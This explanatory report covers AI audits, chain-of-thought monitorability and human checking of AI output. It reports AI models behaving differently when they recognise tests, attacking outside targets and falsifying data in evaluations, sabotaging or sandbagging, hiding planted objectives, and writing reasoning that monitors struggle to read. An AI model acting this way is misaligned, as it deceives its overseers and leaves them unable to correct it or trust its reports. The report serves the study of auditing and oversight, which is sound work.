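A proof may run to thousands of lines, but a person has to read only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and any unproved assumptions. They can also test the statement on cases with known answers, such as a pump that has given 3 units when the limit is 2. The reader must understand both the formal language and the subject. A pharmacist who cannot read Lean would not notice the mistake in the pump's specification, and a programmer might not know the right dose limit.

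## Why is it hard to audit a model's decisions?

No one can yet prove that a large language model will always behave as required, so a hospital or regulator that wants assurance has to rely on an audit. Tests can reveal faults but cannot rule them out, and the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Auditors also struggle to find out why a model gave a particular answer, because its explanation may not match how it reached the answer and researchers can interpret only some of the calculations inside it.

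### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the access the auditor gets. With black-box access, the auditor can only send questions and read replies, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and activations and can fine-tune it (train it further). "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's data, code, documents and internal test results.

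For the clinic's chatbot, each kind of evidence answers a different question.

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to chosen questions | That the model gives dangerous advice about a certain pair of drugs | What it does on questions nobody asked |
| Token probabilities | How close a correct reply came to being a wrong one | Why the probabilities have those values |
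| Weights and activations | Whether changing an internal value changes the advice | What most of the internal values mean |
| Written reasoning | Which considerations the model put into words | Whether those considerations produced the answer |
| Training data | Whether the model saw false claims about the drugs | Whether those claims affected this answer |
| Company records | What the developer tested and knew before release | How the model behaves in cases the developer never tried |

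Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the system's inputs and outputs, miss too much. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities that safety training had only suppressed. A black-box auditor cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

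Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access. In their view, a bad reply is conclusive evidence about the system, while a suspicious line in the code or training data may have had no effect. Black-box tests are also cheaper to repeat and work on any type of model. But Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often audits need it.

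Cen and Alur suggest deciding what access an auditor should have by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "this chatbot is safe", and decides in advance how much evidence would overturn it. If the clinic presumes that the chatbot is safe, a short test that finds nothing leaves it in use, but if the clinic presumes that it is unsafe, the same test may be too short to overturn that presumption.

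### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from those that clinicians really ask, and the model gives no dangerous reply. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

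For small p, the left side is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 3,000 tests produce no dangerous replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out one failure in a thousand, which would mean 10,000 dangerous replies in ten million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. If a pharmacist spent one minute judging each reply, that would be about 25 years of full-time work.

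The formula assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. An auditor who writes 300 questions and rewords each one ten times also has 3,000 tests, but the model will often get all ten versions right or all ten wrong. If this happened with every question, the 3,000 tests would provide only as much evidence as 300, and the bound would rise to 1%.

A mismatch between the test questions and real ones can cause a larger error. Suppose the test questions all use generic drug names, while a fifth of real questions use brand names, and the model fails on 5% of the brand-name questions. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the supposed upper bound. Running more tests with generic names would lower the bound further without making it more accurate.

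Small differences in the wording of a model's instructions can change an audit's result considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and counted how often it attacked outside targets. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An auditor who tried only the more explicit wording would have reported a rate 30 times lower.

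### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The 3/n bound would then apply only to the model's behaviour in tests, and even three million test replies without a failure would be no evidence of how it answers a question that looks real.

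OpenAI tried to make its tests realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that test recognition does not explain the whole improvement, although the models may sometimes have recognised a test without mentioning it.

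Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own test environments. References to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Because Astra's reasoning so often included references to being tested, and because Apollo had only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

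A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute notes that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. If Astra attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the test would overstate the danger to real ones. The institute has not yet established how much this reasoning affected Astra's actions.

### Why the model gave this answer

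When a model makes a bad decision, the person affected usually wants to know why. A common way to explain it is with feature-importance scores, which assign each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. The simplest method removes one part at a time and measures how much the output changes.

Suppose a program flags patients as high-risk if their records mention warfarin or an earlier stomach bleed, and one patient's record mentions both. If an auditor deletes either fact alone, the flag stays because of the other. Each fact therefore appears to have no effect when tested separately, although the two facts are the entire reason for the flag.

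A more elaborate method, Shapley values, adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each. In this case it gives each fact a score of one half. It would give the same scores if the program flagged only patients who took warfarin *and* had an earlier bleed. The scores are mathematically correct in both cases, but an auditor can't tell from them which rule the program follows. The difference matters to the patient, because stopping warfarin would remove the flag under the "and" rule but not under the "or" rule.

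Real models have far more inputs and no simple rule to compare the scores with. Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based only on changing the inputs are often misleading and can fail to identify what caused the output.

An auditor can also ask a language model for its reasons, but the model writes its explanation as it writes any other text, by choosing likely tokens. It has no record of its calculations to consult. Casper and colleagues note that such explanations tend not to match the model's actual reasoning.

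### Experiments on written reasoning

The reasoning that many models write before they answer, called a chain of thought, seems more promising, because the model reads this text while it produces the answer. Researchers have tested whether it is faithful by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as "A professor told me the answer is B".
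3. They select the cases in which the model switched to B.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 200 answers and the model's reasoning mentions it in 60 of them. The reasoning then includes the known cause of the change in 30% of cases. Some answers would have changed by chance, so the researchers also have to repeat the original question without the hint.

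*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that two studies, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025, found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. Newer models may do this less. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), one comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

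Other experiments change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes studies on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or inserted a mistake. If a model still answers "Yes" after someone inserts an error that should lead to "No", the written steps probably didn't determine the answer. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good score on mathematics problems may not carry over to medical advice.

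Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. For example, a model might answer "Yes" when asked whether drug A is riskier than drug B, and "Yes" again when asked whether B is riskier than A. At least one justification must be wrong, and the model may have been biased towards "Yes" regardless of the drugs. In the paper's tests, reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

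An auditor may not need complete faithfulness. To catch misconduct, the auditor only needs the reasoning to contain a sign of it, a property called monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains one way to measure this. Researchers change the model's input, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and test whether a monitor can infer the reason from the chain of thought. Earlier work with this method found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor.

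Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, instead had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The leading models of the time scored highly on both. But a model can settle on an answer first and then write a legible, complete argument to justify it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study in which models often continued to write reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

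A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, according to work cited in the same paper. This kind of audit therefore suits a long dosage calculation better than the clinic's question about warfarin and ibuprofen. A capable model can answer that question without working anything out, so the reasons it writes down may have little to do with its answer.

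### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information when the model misbehaved, and Astra had more control over what it wrote there. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

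The system card adds that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning, but the finding still matters for audits because a model that doesn't need to write down its steps can leave a monitor with only its actions to judge. A monitor can recognise a deleted database from the action alone, but it would have trouble telling deliberately poor research from an honest mistake.

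OpenAI stresses that much of its evidence comes from deliberately hostile tests, and that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol overall. But it says that if the trend continues in future models, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring.

It is unclear why Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by its use of looped transformers, a design that passes data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation without writing text. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control, which increased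 during reinforcement learning.

Outside auditors can read a model's chain of thought only if the developer shares it. Apollo could read Astra's on two of Apollo's three days of testing. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare how often Astra recognized that it was being tested with how often an older model, GPT-5.5, did.

### Blind searches for planted behaviour

When a normal audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers can tell the difference by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective that the company had trained into a model.

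People can take part in such a test only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same task to an AI agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal calculations. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents' success depended heavily on the training-data search and the internal tools, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access. Anthropic had used this task to develop the agents, so these rates may be too high.

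A larger experiment gave less support to internal tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

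The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat window and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a second model wrote the beginnings of many texts, without the usual division into user and assistant, and the audited model continued them. This is a black-box method, but it requires more control than a normal chat service gives its customers.

Tools for examining the models' internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the group of models where they helped most, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the models trained more strongly against confessing. Part of the problem was that the agent used its evidence poorly. One model's planted fault was to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem. An internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about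 puzzles and code.

The success rates probably overstate how useful the agent would be in a real audit, where someone would have to check all ten guesses, most of them wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that faults planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that arise during normal training.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and made no special effort to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor, given two hours, then classified all five models correctly.

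The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. In an invented example, if five of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct and the rest score 2, the average is 2.02. The human auditor succeeded because he read the highest-scoring conversations himself.

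Deliberate concealment makes audits much less reliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after gaining permission to train them.

An auditor can use these detection rates to calculate how likely it is that a model that passes has a hidden fault. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden fault, and the audit finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have a fault and the audit misses 84 of them. It passes those 84 along with the 800 models that have no fault, so a model that passes still has a 9.5% chance of a hidden fault.

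### What examining the internals can establish

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal calculations mean. One of its main tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or idea. A feature that is active during a reply may not affect the answer, so researchers suppress it to see whether the answer changes.

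*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) looked for the features behind three planted objectives, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. It found features that were on average 5 to 22 times as active in replies that pursued an objective as in ordinary replies. Suppressing them strongly enough eliminated the planted behaviour, which is good evidence that they helped to cause it. But the researchers already had replies in which the model promoted the dessert, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown fault would first have to find replies that show it.

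Showing that a model lacks a trait is harder than showing that it has one. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' political views. If a classifier cannot work out a user's politics from the model's activations, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of polite replies. Even so, the model may represent the information in a form that the classifier can't read. Casper and colleagues describe thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

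Interpretability can therefore support a claim about a particular reply, but it can't yet be used to certify a whole model. Suppose the clinic asks whether warfarin and ibuprofen interact, and the model answers that they don't "because the two drugs belong to different classes". An auditor with the weights might find a feature for drug classes, suppress it, and see the answer change to "Yes". That would be evidence that the stated reason contributed to the error. The auditor still wouldn't know which other drug pairs the model gets wrong for the same reason, or whether it gets some wrong for a different one.

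## How often do people check what AI tells them?

Researchers see little checking when they record what people do with AI output, but when asked, most people say that they check. Both findings can be accurate, because many survey questions ask whether someone has ever checked an answer, or ever failed to, rather than how often they check. The clinic would most like to know how often clinicians catch wrong replies. The closest measurement comes from software testers, who stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

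### Clicks on sources

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of some searches, with links to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) measured how often people click those links, using browsing records from 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025 these adults made 68,879 different searches, 12,593 of which produced a summary. When they visited a results page with a summary, they clicked a link in the summary 1% of the time.

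Pew had to infer these clicks, because the app recorded which pages people visited but not what was on them. In April, Pew ran every search again and saved up to three of the source links in each summary. It counted a click if the next page the person had visited matched one of those links. This method would have missed a click on a fourth source, or on a source that Google had dropped by April. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted the click as coming from the summary, which raises the figure. The true rate would be 10% only if Pew had missed nine clicks in ten.

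*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports a rate of about 1%. It too analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, so it probably uses the same data and is not independent confirmation.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They left the browser straight after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search. They appeared for 60% of queries that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for 18% of all queries, and people asking a simple question may not need to click.

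Pew's panel members were doing what they normally do, and few of them may have been trying to check anything. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates a reason to check by asking them to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at any source, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5.

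How low 12% is depends on whether it is a percentage of references or of answers. In another part of the study, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If the students clicked on 12% of all references, they opened about one source per answer, which is fairly diligent. If the figure is a percentage of answers, they opened a source for only about one answer in eight. With 12 students, one or two unusually careful people could also change the result noticeably.

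### What clicks miss

A clinician can check a reply about warfarin and ibuprofen without clicking anything, by comparing it with what they already know, asking the pharmacist or looking in a printed reference book. They may also type a new search, which Pew would have counted as continuing to search Google. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that mouse movements are an incomplete measure of attention, since a student can read the name of a source without moving the mouse to it.

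Counting clicks can also overstate how often people check. Someone may open a source to read more or to buy something, without doubting the summary. Even a person who opens an article to check a claim may read only the headline.

Many answers aren't worth checking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people see 1,000 summaries, of which 50 concern their health or money and 950 concern things like a film's running time. If they open a source for 10 of the 50 and none of the rest, they check 1% of all the summaries but 20% of the ones that matter. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% described trusting a chatbot less when a mistake would matter more. Pew's figures don't separate important searches from trivial ones, so they can't show whether its panel did the same.

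### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. Until August 2026, by default it asked permission first and waited for an answer, so users couldn't overlook the check the way readers can overlook a row of links.

Claude Code users approved nearly all the commands they were asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% earlier in 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97% in August. The rise does not show that users became less careful, since the mix of users and commands may have changed between the two counts.

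A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. If 97% of the commands were safe and useful, a user who read every one closely would also approve 97%. We would need to know what users do with the other 3%, and the approval rate doesn't show that.

The rate also leaves out people who had stopped the agent from asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for command-line commands. Users also commonly set a rule approving anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

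To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic set up an experiment:

1. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.
2. They worked with Claude Code in a specially prepared environment and approved or rejected its requests as they came up.
3. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text was different.
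4. The research company recorded each tester's answer.

Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. A classifier that screens the agent's commands blocked it in 937 of the same cases. Testers caught six of the commands that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both.

This experiment comes closer than click data to what the clinic needs, because a careful person should have rejected every planted command. Testers always had a check available, which is the first of the four steps to a protected patient, so 13.6% is the share who completed the other three by using the check, understanding what they read and acting on it. The experiment can't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and failed to see the danger.

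About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The second figure is only slightly above the 3% of ordinary requests that Claude Code's users reject, so by then testers may have been barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

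The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. That probably made them less careful than a programmer whose own work is at risk. But they knew that someone was judging their performance, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Both facts should have made the test easier than real life.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures when announcing that the classifier would replace permission requests as the standard setting for most individual and team plans, and it promotes the change partly because the agent can then work longer without interruption. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier post. It reported there that the classifier had missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, and said the switch was arguably a step backwards for anyone who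 carefully reviewed every command.

Users were much less likely to approve when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task before starting, and rejected 39% of these plans. But a user may reject a sound plan because they want the program to work differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users found mistakes.

### How researchers check AI-written code

Approving a command takes one click, but deciding whether a finished program is correct can take hours. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) asked scientists who write code to describe one recent task they had used AI for, and how they decided the result was acceptable. They collected answers in July and August 2025, almost all from the United States, and analysed 506.

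Suppose a hospital researcher asks for a program to calculate the average dose per kilogram of body weight, and the program leaves out every patient whose weight is missing, without warning. Some of the checks the scientists described would be much more likely than others to reveal the omission.

| Check | Share of accounts | Would it reveal the missing patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | No, because it runs without an error |
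| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Only if the output includes the number of patients and the researcher notices that it is too low |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | If the researcher spots the line that drops them |
| Looking at a chart | 16.2% | Probably not, since the chart would look normal |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% | If it explains how the program treats missing values |
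| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | If the known result includes patients without a recorded weight |
| Running a set of automated tests | 2.8% | If someone has written a test with a missing weight |
| Asking a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% | If that person reads the code or knows how many patients there should be |

Some scientists described several checks, but about half described only one. The most common check, running the code, mainly catches programs that fail outright.

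These percentages don't measure how often people check in general, because O'Brien and colleagues asked *how* people had judged the output, which assumes they had judged it. A scientist who had pasted the code into a project without checking it had little reason to say so. On the other hand, the researchers counted a check only if the answer stated it explicitly. For example, someone who wrote that they had looked at the finished chart must have run the code, but was not counted as having run it.

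The low figure for colleagues is harder to dismiss. Only 2% of the scientists described involving another person in the AI-assisted task, although about a third said in answer to a different question that code review was a regular part of their work. In code review, another person reads the code before anyone relies on it. Many of the AI-assisted tasks were small, such as changing the colours in a chart, and wouldn't normally need a review. Others were statistical analyses and simulations, where a mistake could end up in a published result.

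Professional software developers may check more. GitHub Copilot is an AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers using it spent a substantial share of their time verifying its suggestions, according to a study by Mozannar and colleagues that O'Brien and colleagues cite. Reading a suggestion before accepting it is a check, but it leaves no record that a colleague or auditor could inspect later.

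The scientists who felt sure they could evaluate the output did not reliably check it with different methods than those who felt unsure did. The more confident scientists tended to trust the tool and themselves more.

### Citations that nobody looked up

Checking a legal citation is much simpler than checking a program, because a lawyer can look up the case in a database. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. They had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and had stood by it after the court questioned the citations. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, and it had answered that it was. In a survey, he might have reported this as checking.

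Consultants have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia apologised for several AI-generated errors in an A$440,000 report for the Australian government (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025, *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*).

Cases like these show that professionals sometimes skip an easy check even when their reputation depends on it, but they don't show how often. Court records don't identify the lawyers who look up every citation and delete the invented ones, or those whose invented citations nobody notices. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI and look up the citations in a random sample of them.

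### Why surveys seem to disagree

Two surveys from 2025 appear to disagree about how often people check AI output. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) found that 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria checked AI output against other sources. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. The second survey covered 47 countries, and the consulting firm KPMG helped fund it.

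The wording explains most of the conflict. Oyemike and colleagues counted people as checking if they named any outside source they checked against, such as Google or Wikipedia, and as not checking if they said only that they found the AI's answers satisfactory. The 84.6% could therefore include someone who looked up one answer in a hundred.

Gillespie and colleagues counted in the opposite direction. When they asked students how often they had relied on AI output in their studies without evaluating it, 24% said never, 27% said rarely and 49% said sometimes or more often. The researchers combined the last two groups into a headline figure of 76%. They compare this directly with the 66% for employees, so they almost certainly counted employees in the same way, and the 66% could include people who check nearly every answer.

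A simple model shows how little such questions reveal. Suppose that everyone asks an AI system 50 questions, and checks each answer with the same probability q. Then:

share who have ever checked = 1 − (1 − q)<sup>50</sup>

share who have ever failed to check = 1 − q<sup>50</sup>

A researcher who asked people only whether they had ever checked an AI's answer, and whether they had ever failed to, would get almost the same results from careless users as from careful ones. Suppose each person receives 50 answers and has a 10% chance of checking each one, independently of the others. About 99.5% of people will check at least one answer, and practically all will leave at least one unchecked. If the chance of checking is 90%, the two figures are reversed.

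Real surveys give lower figures, because people forget and because some people always check and others never do. But the two results would be compatible even if they came from a single group. If 84.6% of people sometimes check and 66% sometimes don't, at least 50.6% do both.

The surveys sampled different groups, which may also explain some of the difference. Oyemike and colleagues recruited people through social media and professional networks. About 95% were under 35, and 79% used AI every day. Gillespie and colleagues asked 32,352 workers about their jobs. In the African survey, people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say that they cross-checked (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others).

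Even people who do cross-check may do so only lightly. The typical respondent in Kenya and Nigeria named one source, and Google was by far the most common. Google often puts an AI summary at the top of its results, so some respondents may have been comparing one AI system's answer with another's.

The 66% figure has also changed meaning as others have repeated it. Lockey and Gillespie wrote that employees "have relied on AI output without evaluating it", which some may have done only once. Ryser and colleagues described the same 66% as employees who "trust LLM outputs without checking them", which sounds like a habit.

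### Surveys that ask how often

Questions about frequency are more informative. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 53% of employees with some training in AI said they engaged critically with it most of the time or always, for example by verifying its output before using it, compared with 40% of those without training. Yet the trained employees were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%), even after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI. These results are compatible because someone who usually checks AI output can still report having skipped a check.

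Other surveys also suggest that many people check some of the time. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated how often they double-checked chatbot answers at 3.41 on average, slightly above the midpoint of 3. They were evenly balanced on whether they checked only answers that seemed obviously false. But Ryser and colleagues report that fewer than one in three users in the 2025 EY AI Sentiment Index regularly verified AI content.

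All these answers depend on what people mean by words such as "often". *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) surveyed employees about an AI tool that answered human-resources questions. 48% said they clicked on the sources sometimes or often, and 52% said rarely or never. The 48% is far higher than Pew's 1%, but an employee who opened a source for one answer in twenty might say "sometimes". Employees asking about parental leave also have more reason to read the official policy than most people have to follow up a Google search.

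Respondents may also overstate careful habits such as checking, according to Oyemike and colleagues, who suggest comparing what people report with records of what they do. If the employees' company had logged their clicks, it could have counted how many times those who answered "sometimes" had clicked.

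## Why do people leave AI output unchecked?

Checking an AI answer often takes more effort than the expected benefit to the user justifies, so even a sensible user will leave many answers unchecked. People also check less than they should by this measure, because their attention drifts when a system is nearly always right. But experiments have also found people making the opposite mistake and rejecting correct advice.

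### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check costs $10 of a clinician's time and finds 70% of errors, and each error found avoids a $500 loss. If 2% of replies are wrong, a check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7 on average, so the clinician should skip it. If 5% are wrong, it saves $17.50, so the clinician should check. The break-even error rate is $10 / (0.7 × $500), or about 2.9%.

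The relevant p is the chance that this particular reply is wrong. If a reply about warfarin seems odd and the clinician puts the chance of an error at 20%, checking it is worth $70, even if the model's average error rate is 2%.

Whether a check is worthwhile for someone also depends on how much of the loss they bear. Suppose the patient and the insurer bear $450 of the $500 loss and the clinician bears only $50. At a 5% error rate, the check is still worth $17.50 to all three together, but only $1.75 to the clinician, who has to spend $10 to make it. A clinician who considered only their own interests would skip it even when paying full attention.

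A more accurate model can let more errors reach patients. At a 5% error rate, the model makes 50 errors in 1,000 replies. A clinician who follows the rule and counts the full $500 checks every reply and finds 35 of the errors, so 15 reach patients. At a 2% error rate, the clinician stops checking and all 20 errors reach patients. The total cost still falls, from $17,500 (including $10,000 for checking) to $10,000.

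The remaining errors may also be harder to find. If a new model no longer invents drug names but still misjudges unusual cases, a quick check will catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If that share, d, falls from 70% to 30%, the break-even error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%, so checking is worthwhile in fewer cases even though each remaining error does as much harm as before.

### Following advice and trusting silence

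Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. For example, a chatbot says that ibuprofen can be taken with warfarin, and the clinician prescribes it although the package leaflet warns against the combination. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, an AI summary of the patient's record leaves out the warfarin, and the clinician never opens the record.

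The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to signal and followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them.

A more recent experiment found a similar effect when software made no suggestion. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked and labelled passages of text, some with software that suggested passages. Of the passages the software did not suggest, the median expert with suggestions marked 58%, while the median expert without them marked 74%. The experts did better at judging the suggestions they were shown, but in one condition they still kept a third of those that marked the wrong stretch of text.

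### Why attention falls when a system is usually right

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that seems reliable. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked it to situations where monitoring competes with other tasks for attention. A clinician reading an AI reply between patients is in this position. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to verify.

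Reliability can make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied (cited in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Some of this decline could come from people reasonably learning that errors are rare. Suppose a clinician checks every reply and estimates the error rate with a standard formula, 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of replies checked without finding an error. After 34 such replies, the estimate is 1/36, or 2.8%, which is below the break-even rate of 2.9%, so the clinician stops checking.

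But the true error rate might be 5%. Since each check finds 70% of errors, the clinician would find an error in only 3.5% of replies, and the chance of finding none in 34 replies is 0.965<sup>34</sup>, about 30%. Nearly a third of clinicians would therefore stop checking a model they should keep checking. Once they stop, they no longer get the evidence that would correct their estimate.

This kind of learning cannot explain why people who do look at an output miss an obvious fault. In the coding-agent experiment, most testers approved the dangerous command even though they were shown its text.

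### When correcting an error takes more work

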